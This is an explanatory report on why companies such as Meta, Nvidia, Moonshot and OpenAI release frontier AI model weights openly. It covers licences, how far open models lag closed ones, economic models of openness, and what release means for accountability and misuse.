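# Why companies release frontier AI models openly, and what that means for accountability and misuse

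## What a company gives away when it releases a model openly

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download, run and change. Most of the strongest AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, are closed models. Customers send requests to servers that the developer or a partner controls and get answers back, but they never hold the model itself. Yet a number of companies train models at great expense and then let anyone download them, including Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France, and Amazon, Google and Nvidia in the United States. Some of these models come close to the frontier, the highest capability available at the time. People in the field disagree about whether releasing them is wise and who should be accountable when someone uses a downloaded model to do harm. Much of that disagreement depends on what the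 company hands over and what it keeps.

### Weights

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through many layers of arithmetic, and predicts the text that should follow. The weights are the learned numbers used in this arithmetic. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions are good. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk. The software developer Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

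Anyone who has that file can do things that customers of a closed service cannot. They can run the model on their own machines, so a hospital or bank doesn't have to send its records to an outside company. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples to change how it behaves. According to AI Central's newsletter explainer *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, this takes hours on a single high-end graphics chip, using a shortcut that leaves most of the original numbers alone. They can also keep using the model for as long as they like, whereas when Anthropic retired two Claude models from its service in 2026, every product built on them had to switch or stop working. Finally, they can share copies of the model and remove things from it, including safeguards, the measures a developer builds in to stop a model from helping with harm.

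Hardware limits all this for the largest models. RedMonk thinks people are very unlikely to run K3 on local machines, and most K3 users will have to rent access from someone with a data centre.

### The parts of a release

Most developers who release a model openly publish the weights but keep back the training code, the training data, and the recipe, meaning the record of how they gathered and filtered the data and which settings they used in training. Someone who has only the weights can use and alter the model but, as AI Central points out, cannot find out which sources it was trained on, check them for bias or copyrighted text, or rebuild the model independently.

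Whether such a release deserves the name "open source" is an old quarrel with a fairly precise answer. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, without asking permission. Because those freedoms mean little without the right materials, it also requires three things:

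- the parameters, weights included
- the complete source code for training and running the system
- information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system"

The training data itself may stay private in some cases. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of medical records, which a hospital cannot lawfully publish but can describe closely enough for another hospital to assemble a similar set from its own patients. Critics wanted all training data to be made public. The OSI replied that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on freely shareable material.

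Few well-known models meet even the softer rule. When volunteers tested the definition, five models passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and the Grok model from Elon Musk's X failed because they lacked required parts, had incompatible terms, or both. The OSI calls these results a learning exercise and does not certify models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe. Its chart confusingly lists the ten points of the OSI's older software definition as the yardstick, although the data recipe is a requirement of the 2024 AI definition. Outside those sixteen, Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. But the leading models called "open" in 2026 are only open-weight.

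### Licences

The download comes with a licence, and the terms vary considerably. Permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT, come from the software world. They let people use, change and sell the material, and require little more than keeping the legal notices attached. AI Central lists Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, and Z.ai's GLM-5 under MIT.

Other companies write their own terms, usually to keep large competitors from profiting from the model. Moonshot AI has tightened its terms with each generation. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was the MIT licence with one added requirement, that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2". The K3 licence keeps that rule and adds a stricter one. A business that sells access to models, and whose corporate group takes in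 more than $20 million over twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The newsletter Interconnected called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Alibaba's terms vary by model size. RedMonk notes that the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max carries the Apache licence, while the 2.4-trillion-parameter version has commercial restrictions.

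A permissive licence does not make a model open source as the Open Source Initiative (OSI) defines it. The OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry an OSI-approved licence, but warns that this does not show they meet the OSI's AI definition. A company can release weights under Apache 2.0 and still disclose nothing about the training data. Whether copyright covers weights is also unsettled. If it does not, RedMonk argues, licences that rest on copyright have no legal basis, which matters for any attempt to hold users to their terms.

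### From developer to user

There may be four other parties between the company that trains a model and the person who types a question into it, and Kimi K3 can serve as an example.

Moonshot launched its K3 model on 16 July 2026, only on its own platform. For eleven days K3 was in effect a closed model, because every request went through Moonshot's servers and the company could inspect it, block it or cut off the sender. On 27 July Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, a hub that stores models for others to download. From then on, anyone with enough computing power could run K3 without any contact with Moonshot.

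A modifier might now fine-tune K3 and upload the result to the hub as a derivative model. A host might run either version in its data centre and charge for each request. A deployer, such as a company with a customer-service product, might build on the host's service, and its users may not know which model they are using. None of this traffic passes through Moonshot. The hub can delete its own copy of a file, but not the copies others have downloaded.

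Moonshot retains only limited control, through two licence terms. Large hosts must negotiate with it, and very large deployers must display the model's name. Neither term lets Moonshot see what users ask for. Hosts can see this, and since K3 is too big for most people to run themselves, a good share of its use probably passes through companies that can log requests and ban customers. But that power belongs to the hosts, not Moonshot, and anyone who can afford the hardware can avoid them by running the model themselves.

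The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers can monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw a model only while they control access to it. They lose these abilities permanently once they release the weights, so they have to act beforehand. Moonshot appears to have done so with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported in October that the company had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. The weights went up on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

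### How far open models trail closed ones

How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. The usual measure is how long ago closed models reached the level of the best open-weight model.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up slightly from three months in its earlier study. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better on Epoch's index, a composite of many tests. This rule is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of the statistical resamplings. The lag would have been six months if Epoch had required a strictly higher score. Epoch also gives two reasons to think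 the true gap is wider. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune harder to the public ones, and the leading closed companies do not always release their best models.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, presents the gap as smaller, though much of the difference is in the units. Its July headline was a performance gap of "just 3%". In its September edition, the best open model is three points behind the leader on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, at 60% of the price. The same edition also gives a lag of about 4.4 months, close to Epoch's, based on data on task length, a measure devised by the research organisation METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the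 time. Mozilla estimates that closed models' task length has doubled about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models do.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), dated 3 December, has the newest figures. By then, 93 days had passed since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out.

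The three-month gap amounts to near-parity on some tests but not on others, as the table that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo on 1 December shows. Scores are out of 100, and "the previous generation of closed models" means GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed, previous generation | Best closed, current generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 77.9 | 69.2 | 75.2 |
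| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 63.3 | 20.8 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (science and machine learning) | 35.7 | 9.0 | 70.2 |
| ProgramBench (writing programs) | 24.1 | 21.7 | 68.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own long tasks) | 20.5 | 7.3 | 72.6 |

On DeepSWE, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats every closed model in the comparison. On Ultra Long Horizon, the best open model, Ergo, scores less than a third as high as Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon ran most of these tests and has a product to sell, but the Ultra Long Horizon result doesn't favor that product.

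The table also helps explain how open models can be only a few months behind closed ones and still score fifty points lower. In every row, the best open model beats the previous closed generation. But closed models improved so much on long tasks from one generation to the next, from 7.3 to 72.6 on Amazon's test, that a lag of a few months now means a large gap in capability.

An average can hide this. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a trend line to the open models' lag on Artificial Analysis's headline index and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December. Dborin, who founded an AI company, then did the same for eighteen separate benchmarks and found that the average lag stayed flat at just under five months for the whole period. Much of the overall improvement had come in coding. When 3 December arrived, Raschka's figure of 93 days, from a different index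 by the same firm, was closer to the flat line than to zero.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has a less charitable explanation for the good headline scores. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) wrote that open models can be "superficially quite strong" but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Anthropic sells closed models, so Clark has an interest in this view. Still, it fits both Epoch's remark about private tests and Amazon's table. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Claude Opus 5.5 on the public DeepSWE benchmark, but scores 58.6 against Opus's 85.3 on a set of coding tasks that Amazon keeps out of training data. The same pattern could arise if Amazon's tasks are harder, so this evidence is only suggestive.

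Even so, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic built its revenue on.

For misuse, open models' lag behind closed ones may matter most in hacking. On AISI's short tests of particular hacking skills, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated break-in to a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot plan over a long task. Kimi K3 later got further, averaging 17 steps according to TechInformed, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American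 models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis by Barry using Epoch's own cyber index, puts the newer GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier.

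## The commercial case for giving away a model

Training a model is expensive, even if it ends up a few months behind the frontier. The usual explanation for why some companies still give models away is that they earn their money on something else, which sells better when models are cheap. Nvidia, which sells chips, plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Most leading laboratories keep their models closed because rivals can copy an open model, fine-tune it or turn the company's core technology into a commodity, according to Fortune (2025).

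### Cheap complements

Joel Spolsky, a programmer and co-founder of a small software company, gave this argument its best-known form in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), published on Joel on Software. Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. For instance, cheaper flights to Miami fill more hotel rooms there. A company therefore wants the complements of its own product to cost as little as possible. The lowest price they can sustain is the commodity price, which results when many sellers offer interchangeable goods. Spolsky concluded that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements."

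Spolsky's examples come from computing. IBM documented how parts connected to its PC so that other manufacturers would make cheap add-ins, which helped to sell PCs. Microsoft avoided giving IBM an exclusive licence to its operating system, so it could also license it to the hundreds of manufacturers who cloned the PC and drove its price down. By 2002 IBM was spending millions on open-source software. Spolsky attributed this to IBM becoming a consulting business, which does better when the software its clients need is cheap. Transmeta, a chip company, paid Linus Torvalds to work on Linux because people who buy chips also need an operating system.

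*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) lists work by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole among the studies that treat increased demand for complementary products as a main reason firms open their software. By this reasoning, a release pays only if it raises profit on the complementary product by more than the company would have earned from selling what it gives away. A company that is too small to sell its product well, or has fallen behind the leader, loses little by releasing it and so has the strongest incentive to do so.

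### Meta's reasons

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the company's reasons in a public letter in July 2024, when Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1. Meta makes its money from advertising rather than from selling access to models, so he wrote, in a passage quoted by Fortune, that a release "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research". Zuckerberg also did not want Meta to depend on a rival's platform. Meta's apps have to follow Apple's rules on Apple's phones, and he complained that Apple had used those rules to tax developers and block products. A closed AI supplier might one day hold the same power over Meta. Finally, he expected competition to stay so close that Meta would lose little advantage by giving away any one model.

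Spolsky's argument doesn't fit Meta exactly, because Llama is an input to Meta's products rather than something people buy alongside Instagram. Meta could avoid depending on OpenAI or Google by training Llama and keeping it private, so the wish for independence doesn't by itself explain the release. Zuckerberg argued in his letter that a model used by only one company would fall behind, because nobody outside would build tools for it, make it run faster or adapt chips to it. If he is right, Meta has to release Llama to stay independent, but if outsiders contribute little, a closed model would give it most of the same protection.

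Spolsky had described a similar defensive motive for Netscape's decision to open its browser code. Microsoft was already giving its own browser away, so the decision could hardly make browsing cheaper. But a free alternative could stop Microsoft from gaining a monopoly and then recovering the lost revenue elsewhere, for example by raising the price of Windows.

### Nvidia's interest

Nvidia fits the complement argument much better. In the quarter to October 2026, it reported $115.8 billion in revenue, including $107.6 billion (93%) from its data-centre business. Every model that someone trains or runs is a possible reason to buy or rent more of its chips.

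Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, says in ByteByteGo's *How NVIDIA Builds Open Models for the Age of AI* that the company's open-model programme is not charity. Nvidia grows whenever AI grows, and any team that builds on an open model may become a customer for computing power. The programme also helps Nvidia's engineering, he says, because the company needs to know what future models will demand of its chips and learns this best by building models and putting them in front of real users. NVIDIA's *Open Secret* describes how the company, while working on its Nemotron models, developed a number format that uses only four bits per weight during training and now influences its hardware design. Nvidia could have learned much of this from a closed model, but Catanzaro argues that people easily fool themselves about a model they keep private.

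Cheap models also help Nvidia because business customers who save on software have more to spend on hardware, according to Bill Wong, an analyst quoted in The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Makes Its Latest Show of Support for Open Source AI*. The same article notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are left with less money for the in-house chips they hope will reduce their reliance on Nvidia.

An open model helps Nvidia only if people run it on Nvidia's chips. Chinese companies have lately built the most capable open-weight models, and *Open-Source Speed Demon* reports that these models increasingly suit other hardware. DeepSeek has reportedly trained one entirely on Huawei's chips and software. Nvidia therefore releases its own models partly to keep developers on its platform.

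Nvidia gains from wider use of AI whatever the models are used for, which is a reason to check its claims about safety against other evidence. It may still be right about the public benefits of open models.

### A worked example

The argument reduces to a comparison of four amounts. A company gains by releasing a model if

extra profit on complements + savings from outside improvements > lost model sales + cost of helping rivals

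In this hypothetical example, a cloud company expects a release to bring it $2 billion of extra cloud sales at a 30% margin, or $0.6 billion of extra profit. For simplicity, suppose that each dollar of lost model sales is a dollar of lost profit, and that the savings from outside improvements exactly cancel the cost of helping rivals. The table changes only the lost model sales.

| Lost model sales | Extra cloud profit | Net effect of release |
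|---|---|---|
| $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion | gain of $0.4 billion |
| $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion | none |
| $5 billion | $0.6 billion | loss of $4.4 billion |

Releasing the model stops being profitable once more than $0.6 billion of model sales are at stake. With $5 billion at stake, the release would have to bring in almost $17 billion of extra cloud sales to break even. So a company can favour openness while its models earn little and oppose it a few years later when they earn a lot, without changing its principles or reasoning.

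The cost of helping rivals and the savings from outsiders' work cancel out here, but they are the hardest amounts to estimate. In the top row, the release loses money if that cost exceeds those savings by more than $0.4 billion.

### What the formal models add

The example takes the extra and lost sales as given. Economists have built models in which both depend on the company's size, the quality of its AI model and what its customers do next.

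Habibi considers a company that can either permanently release a new language model openly or keep it proprietary for one more period and sell access. Releasing the model lets outsiders improve it, which benefits the company's own products sooner, while waiting brings in fees now. A company with few products that could use the model gains little from faster progress, so it sells access. A company that owned nearly all such products would have such large resources of its own that outside help would hardly matter. The incentive to release therefore follows an inverted U and is strongest for companies in between. Habibi argues that even the technology giants belong in this middle group, because language models have so many uses that no company owns more than a modest share of the products that could use them.

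Habibi also looked at which models developers released openly. The chance of an open release was 10 to 11 percentage points lower for each ten points by which a new model beat the best existing open one on a 100-point benchmark. Big technology companies were about 20% more likely to release a model openly than other for-profit developers. Both results fit the complement argument, but they are correlations, and the paper dates from January 2025, before most of the Chinese releases that now lead among open models. Habibi also predicts that a company with a large quality lead may profit from making open development less efficient, and connects this to large technology companies' calls to regulate open releases of advanced models. Closed developers' warnings therefore need the same scrutiny as Nvidia's reassurances.

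*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that chooses a degree of openness from zero to one. A specialist company then fine-tunes the model, and the two share the revenue. Greater openness reduces the developer's share of the revenue, but it shifts hosting costs to users and improves the developer's reputation. The paper finds that, without regulation, developers tend to partially open weak models, because specialists would not otherwise improve them, and to close strong ones, which sell well as they are. Lighter legal duties for open models can also change the developer's choice.

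Both papers imply that companies close a model when their position is strong. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that a strong position can also lead a company to open its model. The paper's economic model has three players and two periods. An incumbent developer sets a fee for its AI model and decides how open to make it. A deployer adapts the AI model for an application and earns money from users. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing AI model at a low fee, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

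Openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer uses it more and the incumbent earns more in fees. But some of the published material, such as tools and configurations, also makes the entrant's model cheaper to adapt. Against this, the deployer learns the quirks of the incumbent's model by using it, and that experience doesn't carry over. If both developers offer the same terms in the second period, the deployer stays when

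*k* × *Q* ≥ *η*

Here *Q* is how much the deployer adapted and used the model in the first period, *k* is how strongly that experience lowers its later costs, and *η* is how open the incumbent was. The deployer stays with the incumbent if its experience saves it at least as much as the incumbent's openness would save it on the rival's model.

The incumbent then has three strategies worth considering:

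- Harvest: open fully, charge a high fee and let the deployer leave later
- Defend: charge the high fee but restrict openness enough to keep the deployer
- Dominate: charge a low fee so that the deployer builds up experience quickly, which lets the incumbent be fairly open and still keep it

As *k* rises, the incumbent's best strategy can move from Harvest to Defend to Dominate, so openness falls and then rises again. These changes can be sharp. With the parameter values from one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations, their formulas imply that the incumbent switches to Defend when *k* reaches about 0.19, and openness drops from its maximum of 1.5 to 0.32. Openness then rises gradually to 0.42, and jumps to 1.14 when the incumbent switches to Dominate at a *k* of about 0.24.

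This gives a company that sells access to its own models a reason to release them, even if it doesn't sell chips or advertising. Xu and colleagues point to Alibaba, which releases Qwen models and charges for running them on its cloud. In their model, a law requiring full openness could backfire. An incumbent that would have chosen Dominate could no longer keep the deployer, so it would stop charging a low fee to win the deployer's loyalty. The higher fee may discourage more adaptation than the openness encourages. This problem can disappear if deployers can apply their experience to another model.

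These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one deployer, the competing models are about equally capable, and the entrant's fee is fixed. Xu and colleagues warn that low fees, open releases and loyal customers do not prove that a company is following one of the strategies they describe, since better technology or good marketing could produce the same pattern.

### Standards, outside work, hiring and prices

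Companies can gain from a release in ways that are harder to put into an equation. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, groups them under "strategic market openness", in which a company opens a valuable part of its technology to serve its wider goals.

One such goal is to set the standard. Foster quotes Zuckerberg as saying that when other companies standardise on Meta's technology, Meta can more easily bring their innovations into its own products. Google had earlier succeeded at this with TensorFlow, its free software for building AI. TensorFlow works especially well with Google's AI chips, which customers rent through its cloud, so developers who learned the free tool had a reason to pay for the chips. Foster also describes a cheaper tactic, releasing an old or small model as a free sample and reserving the best one for paying customers.

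Outside developers do improve openly released models, but the value of their work to the company that released the model is uncertain. Habibi found a significant increase in research activity among people who work on language models after Meta released the first Llama. A report cited by Xu and colleagues, from the model hub Hugging Face, counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen by August 2026. Most of these are probably of little use to Alibaba, but each one gives a developer some experience with Qwen, and in Xu and colleagues' model, such experience is what keeps customers.

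Openness may also help with hiring. Zuckerberg told investors in early 2024 that researchers want to work on open systems that many people will adopt. A good public model also advertises its makers' skill, which matters most to a company few people have heard of. The value of these benefits is unclear. In Qiu and colleagues' model, even a large gain in reputation is not usually enough for the maker of a very strong AI model to open it.

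Open models also limit what rivals can charge. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites two studies that found open-weight models cost 70% to 90% less to use than closed models of similar ability. This pressure on prices benefits companies that buy AI or sell products that go with it, but hurts companies that depend on model sales. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that it could reduce profit margins at OpenAI and Anthropic just as both prepare to go public.

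### How markets react to open releases

If open models shift profits from one kind of company to another, share prices might move when the models are released. Björkegren's study covers share prices but is mainly about government bonds, because long-term interest rates may reflect investors' expectations of economic growth.

The study covers 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. For each, Björkegren tracked prices from 15 trading days before the announcement to 15 days after, then used a regression to separate the average effects of open and closed releases, allowing for overlapping windows and subtracting the general trend. The yield on 30-year US government bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. The gap of 27 to 30 points is very unlikely to be chance by the usual statistical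 tests, but the rise around open releases is less certain, and it is hard to distinguish from zero when the sample includes only 2023 and 2024. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the effects roughly cancelled out.

The models' test scores, their distance from the frontier, and the nationality of the open developers did not explain the split. Open models may lead many more firms to invest, which would raise demand for borrowing. Investors may also associate open releases with faster growth, or with greater danger. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and other news might have come out around the release dates.

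The share-price results bear on the complement argument, but they are too noisy to settle it. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. When Björkegren added the later releases, the difference turned slightly positive for Google and Amazon. Many of these estimates are not statistically significant.

The most famous case also went against the argument at first. On 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open R1 model, Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value as investors questioned how much spending AI would need. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, later said that R1 had increased demand for computing power, chips and energy, according to DIGITIMES. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter to October 2026 was 110% higher than a year earlier, which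 is consistent with Huang's view, but closed models also drove much of that spending.

### When rivals take the gains

A release may increase demand for cloud computing, but every cloud company can compete for the new business. In the worked example, the company loses $0.2 billion in model sales. If the $2 billion of extra spending instead goes to cloud companies as a whole, the company that paid for the model needs a third of it to break even. If it wins only a fifth, it earns $0.12 billion and would have done better to keep the model closed, while its competitors profit from a model they didn't pay for.

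The complement argument works best for a company with a very large share of the complement, and Nvidia is the clearest case. A smaller company needs some other protection, such as Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, which requires large hosts to negotiate before they sell access. Companies that all stand to gain could also share the cost. Otherwise, economists would expect each to spend too little on open projects.

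Free-riding does less harm when rivals have different priorities. *The Jukebox Mode of Innovation* (Henkel, 2006) seeks to explain why companies that build Linux into their devices voluntarily share code with each other. In Henkel's model, two competitors need the same two complementary technologies but differ in how much each one matters to them. Each company can then concentrate on the technology it cares about more and benefit from its rival's work on the other.

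AI developers also borrow from one another. Nvidia says it has used Alibaba's Qwen to improve its training data and built one family of models on Meta's Llama. One version of Qwen, in turn, uses a technique from researchers at Nvidia and MIT. Nvidia sells chips and Alibaba sells cloud services, so each can borrow from the other without taking its main customers. This is harder for two start-ups that both sell access to models, because they compete for the same customers.

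### Does the argument explain too much?

Almost any release can look like clever strategy in hindsight, since most products have some complement. In one of Spolsky's examples, Sun Microsystems sold hardware but promoted Java, which lets software run on anyone's hardware and so makes hardware more of a commodity. This went directly against the rule, and Spolsky concluded that Sun was acting out of anger at Microsoft. He also admitted that Netscape's managers had probably just gone along with what their programmers wanted. If companies that follow the rule are considered smart and companies that break it are considered confused, no release could count against it. Foster's "strategic market openness" has a similar weakness as an explanation, because its definition covers both commercial and non-commercial goals.

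The argument is more useful for predicting which models a company will hold back. It implies that companies will close models that could earn a lot by themselves, and Habibi's data suggest that they do. Google has all the relevant complements, including a cloud business and its own chips, but it keeps its flagship Gemini models closed and releases the smaller Gemma models. That makes sense if Gemini's sales are worth more than the extra cloud business a release would bring.

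Companies' public statements are weaker evidence, because a company gives up far less by signing a letter than by releasing a flagship model. Axios observes that a company's source of income helps predict its position on open weights, and Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign a July 2026 industry letter supporting them. But OpenAI and Google signed it, although they also sell mostly closed models.

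The complement argument is less convincing for start-ups such as Moonshot, which sell access to their own models and still publish the weights of their best ones, but have no large chip or advertising business that would benefit. More plausible reasons are that a company behind the leaders gives up fewer sales, that openness brings attention the company could not afford to buy, and that few users can run a very large model themselves.

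Meta is the hardest case because Zuckerberg had stated the argument so plainly. The company still relied on advertising for its income in April 2026, when it launched its Muse Spark model without downloadable weights. It still did in August, when it said it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, as Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported. Reliance on advertising therefore cannot by itself explain both decisions. Meta must have changed its estimate of something else, perhaps what the model could earn or how much it would help competitors.

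## Which companies have released, withheld and changed course

If companies give models away to help sell something else, we would expect them to release the models they don't need to sell and withhold a model once it gives them a competitive advantage. Nvidia's releases fit this pattern easily. Other companies' decisions fit less easily. Meta has changed course twice since 2023, OpenAI once withheld a model when it had nothing to sell, and several Chinese start-ups publish the same models they charge for.

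### Meta

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it, and someone leaked the weights about a week later. In July 2023 Meta made Llama 2 free for commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for a licence. Very few companies have that many users, and most of them compete with Meta. Llama 3 and Llama 4 came with similar terms. Meta sold almost no access to its models in those years, so giving them away cost it little revenue.

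Llama 4 disappointed many developers when it came out in April 2025. Meta then rebuilt its AI work around Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without downloadable weights. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Muse Spark scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point behind Claude Opus 4.6 and five behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

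Meta closed its model at about the time it had one that customers might pay for. By August it was selling access to Muse Spark and had launched a coding agent, Muse Code. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* describes a cheaper tier of the same model for customers who let Meta train on their inputs and the model's answers. Meta can't collect that data from people who run downloaded copies, so hosting a model can bring it training data as well as fees.

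Meta also had more money at stake. In an October 2026 interview, Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), Zuckerberg recalled committing something like $100 billion or $200 billion before seeing the new group's models. Meta's finance chief had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026). Meta still depends on advertising, but after spending this much it has a much stronger reason to look for income from the models themselves. The revenue Meta expected from its models probably changed more between Llama and Muse than the revenue it already had.

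Meta continued to release some models openly. In August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark, under Apache 2.0. In September it launched Muse Spark 1.3 but would not say whether it would release the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 12 October it launched a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which is the older version 1.2, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows.

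Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks Muse Wonder behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with GPT-6 Astra. Lambert places Muse Spark Open well below Muse Wonder, behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which had been available for two and three months respectively. Its release therefore gave rivals little they could not already download, but it gave Meta the strongest American open-weight model, at least until Amazon released Ergo about six weeks later.

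Meta gave several reasons for opening some models and keeping others closed. It wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that people should be free to run advanced models wherever they like, including at home, and that open releases help safety research. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that Wang said Meta would generally not open its most powerful models "because of both safety and capabilities". Wang also expects most of the world's AI to run on open models and thinks these should be American. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang expects developers in China to use Meta's model too, and would welcome that.

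The licence gives some evidence about how much safety and commerce each mattered. Meta gave the model extra safety training and checked it against the company's own thresholds for release, and the licence forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses, all of which fits the safety reason. But Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that any company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. (Lambert gives the threshold as $20 million a month.) This term is hard to explain as a safety measure, because large hosts are the companies best able to monitor users, and someone planning an attack can download the model instead. It makes much more sense as a way to get a share of the hosts' revenue.

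Lambert adds that the terms also cover the model's outputs, which leaves it unclear whether other developers may train on those outputs. Lambert expects that many users will ignore the licence and that Meta will pursue only egregious violations.

Two other readings of the October releases seem weaker to me... 

Meta may have been responding to European law. Constantin notes that the EU's AI Act exempts free and open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, which suits a company that opens its weaker models. But Muse Spark Open is large and its licence restricts commercial hosting, so it may not qualify. Meta may also have contradicted itself, because Zuckerberg had said five weeks earlier that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. But he may have meant models that companies keep entirely for internal use, and Meta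 did launch Muse Wonder to users.

### OpenAI

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model, citing the risk that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published smaller versions in stages, including one about half the full size in August. OpenAI released the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November, after saying it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then outsiders had built a replica for about $50,000 in computing costs.

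Commercial motives poorly explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in early 2019, because the company had no product to sell. Critics accused it of exaggerating the danger, and the announcement did bring it attention, but the staged release is roughly what one would expect from people who were worried about misuse and unsure how serious the risk was.

In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. It never published the weights, and it has kept its flagship models closed since. From then on OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to keep its models closed, so it is hard to tell from these decisions which mattered more.

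In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 license. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In January, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company had been on the wrong side of history over open source, but that changing this was not its highest priority. Before the release, OpenAI tested how dangerous the larger model could become if someone fine-tuned it to do harm.

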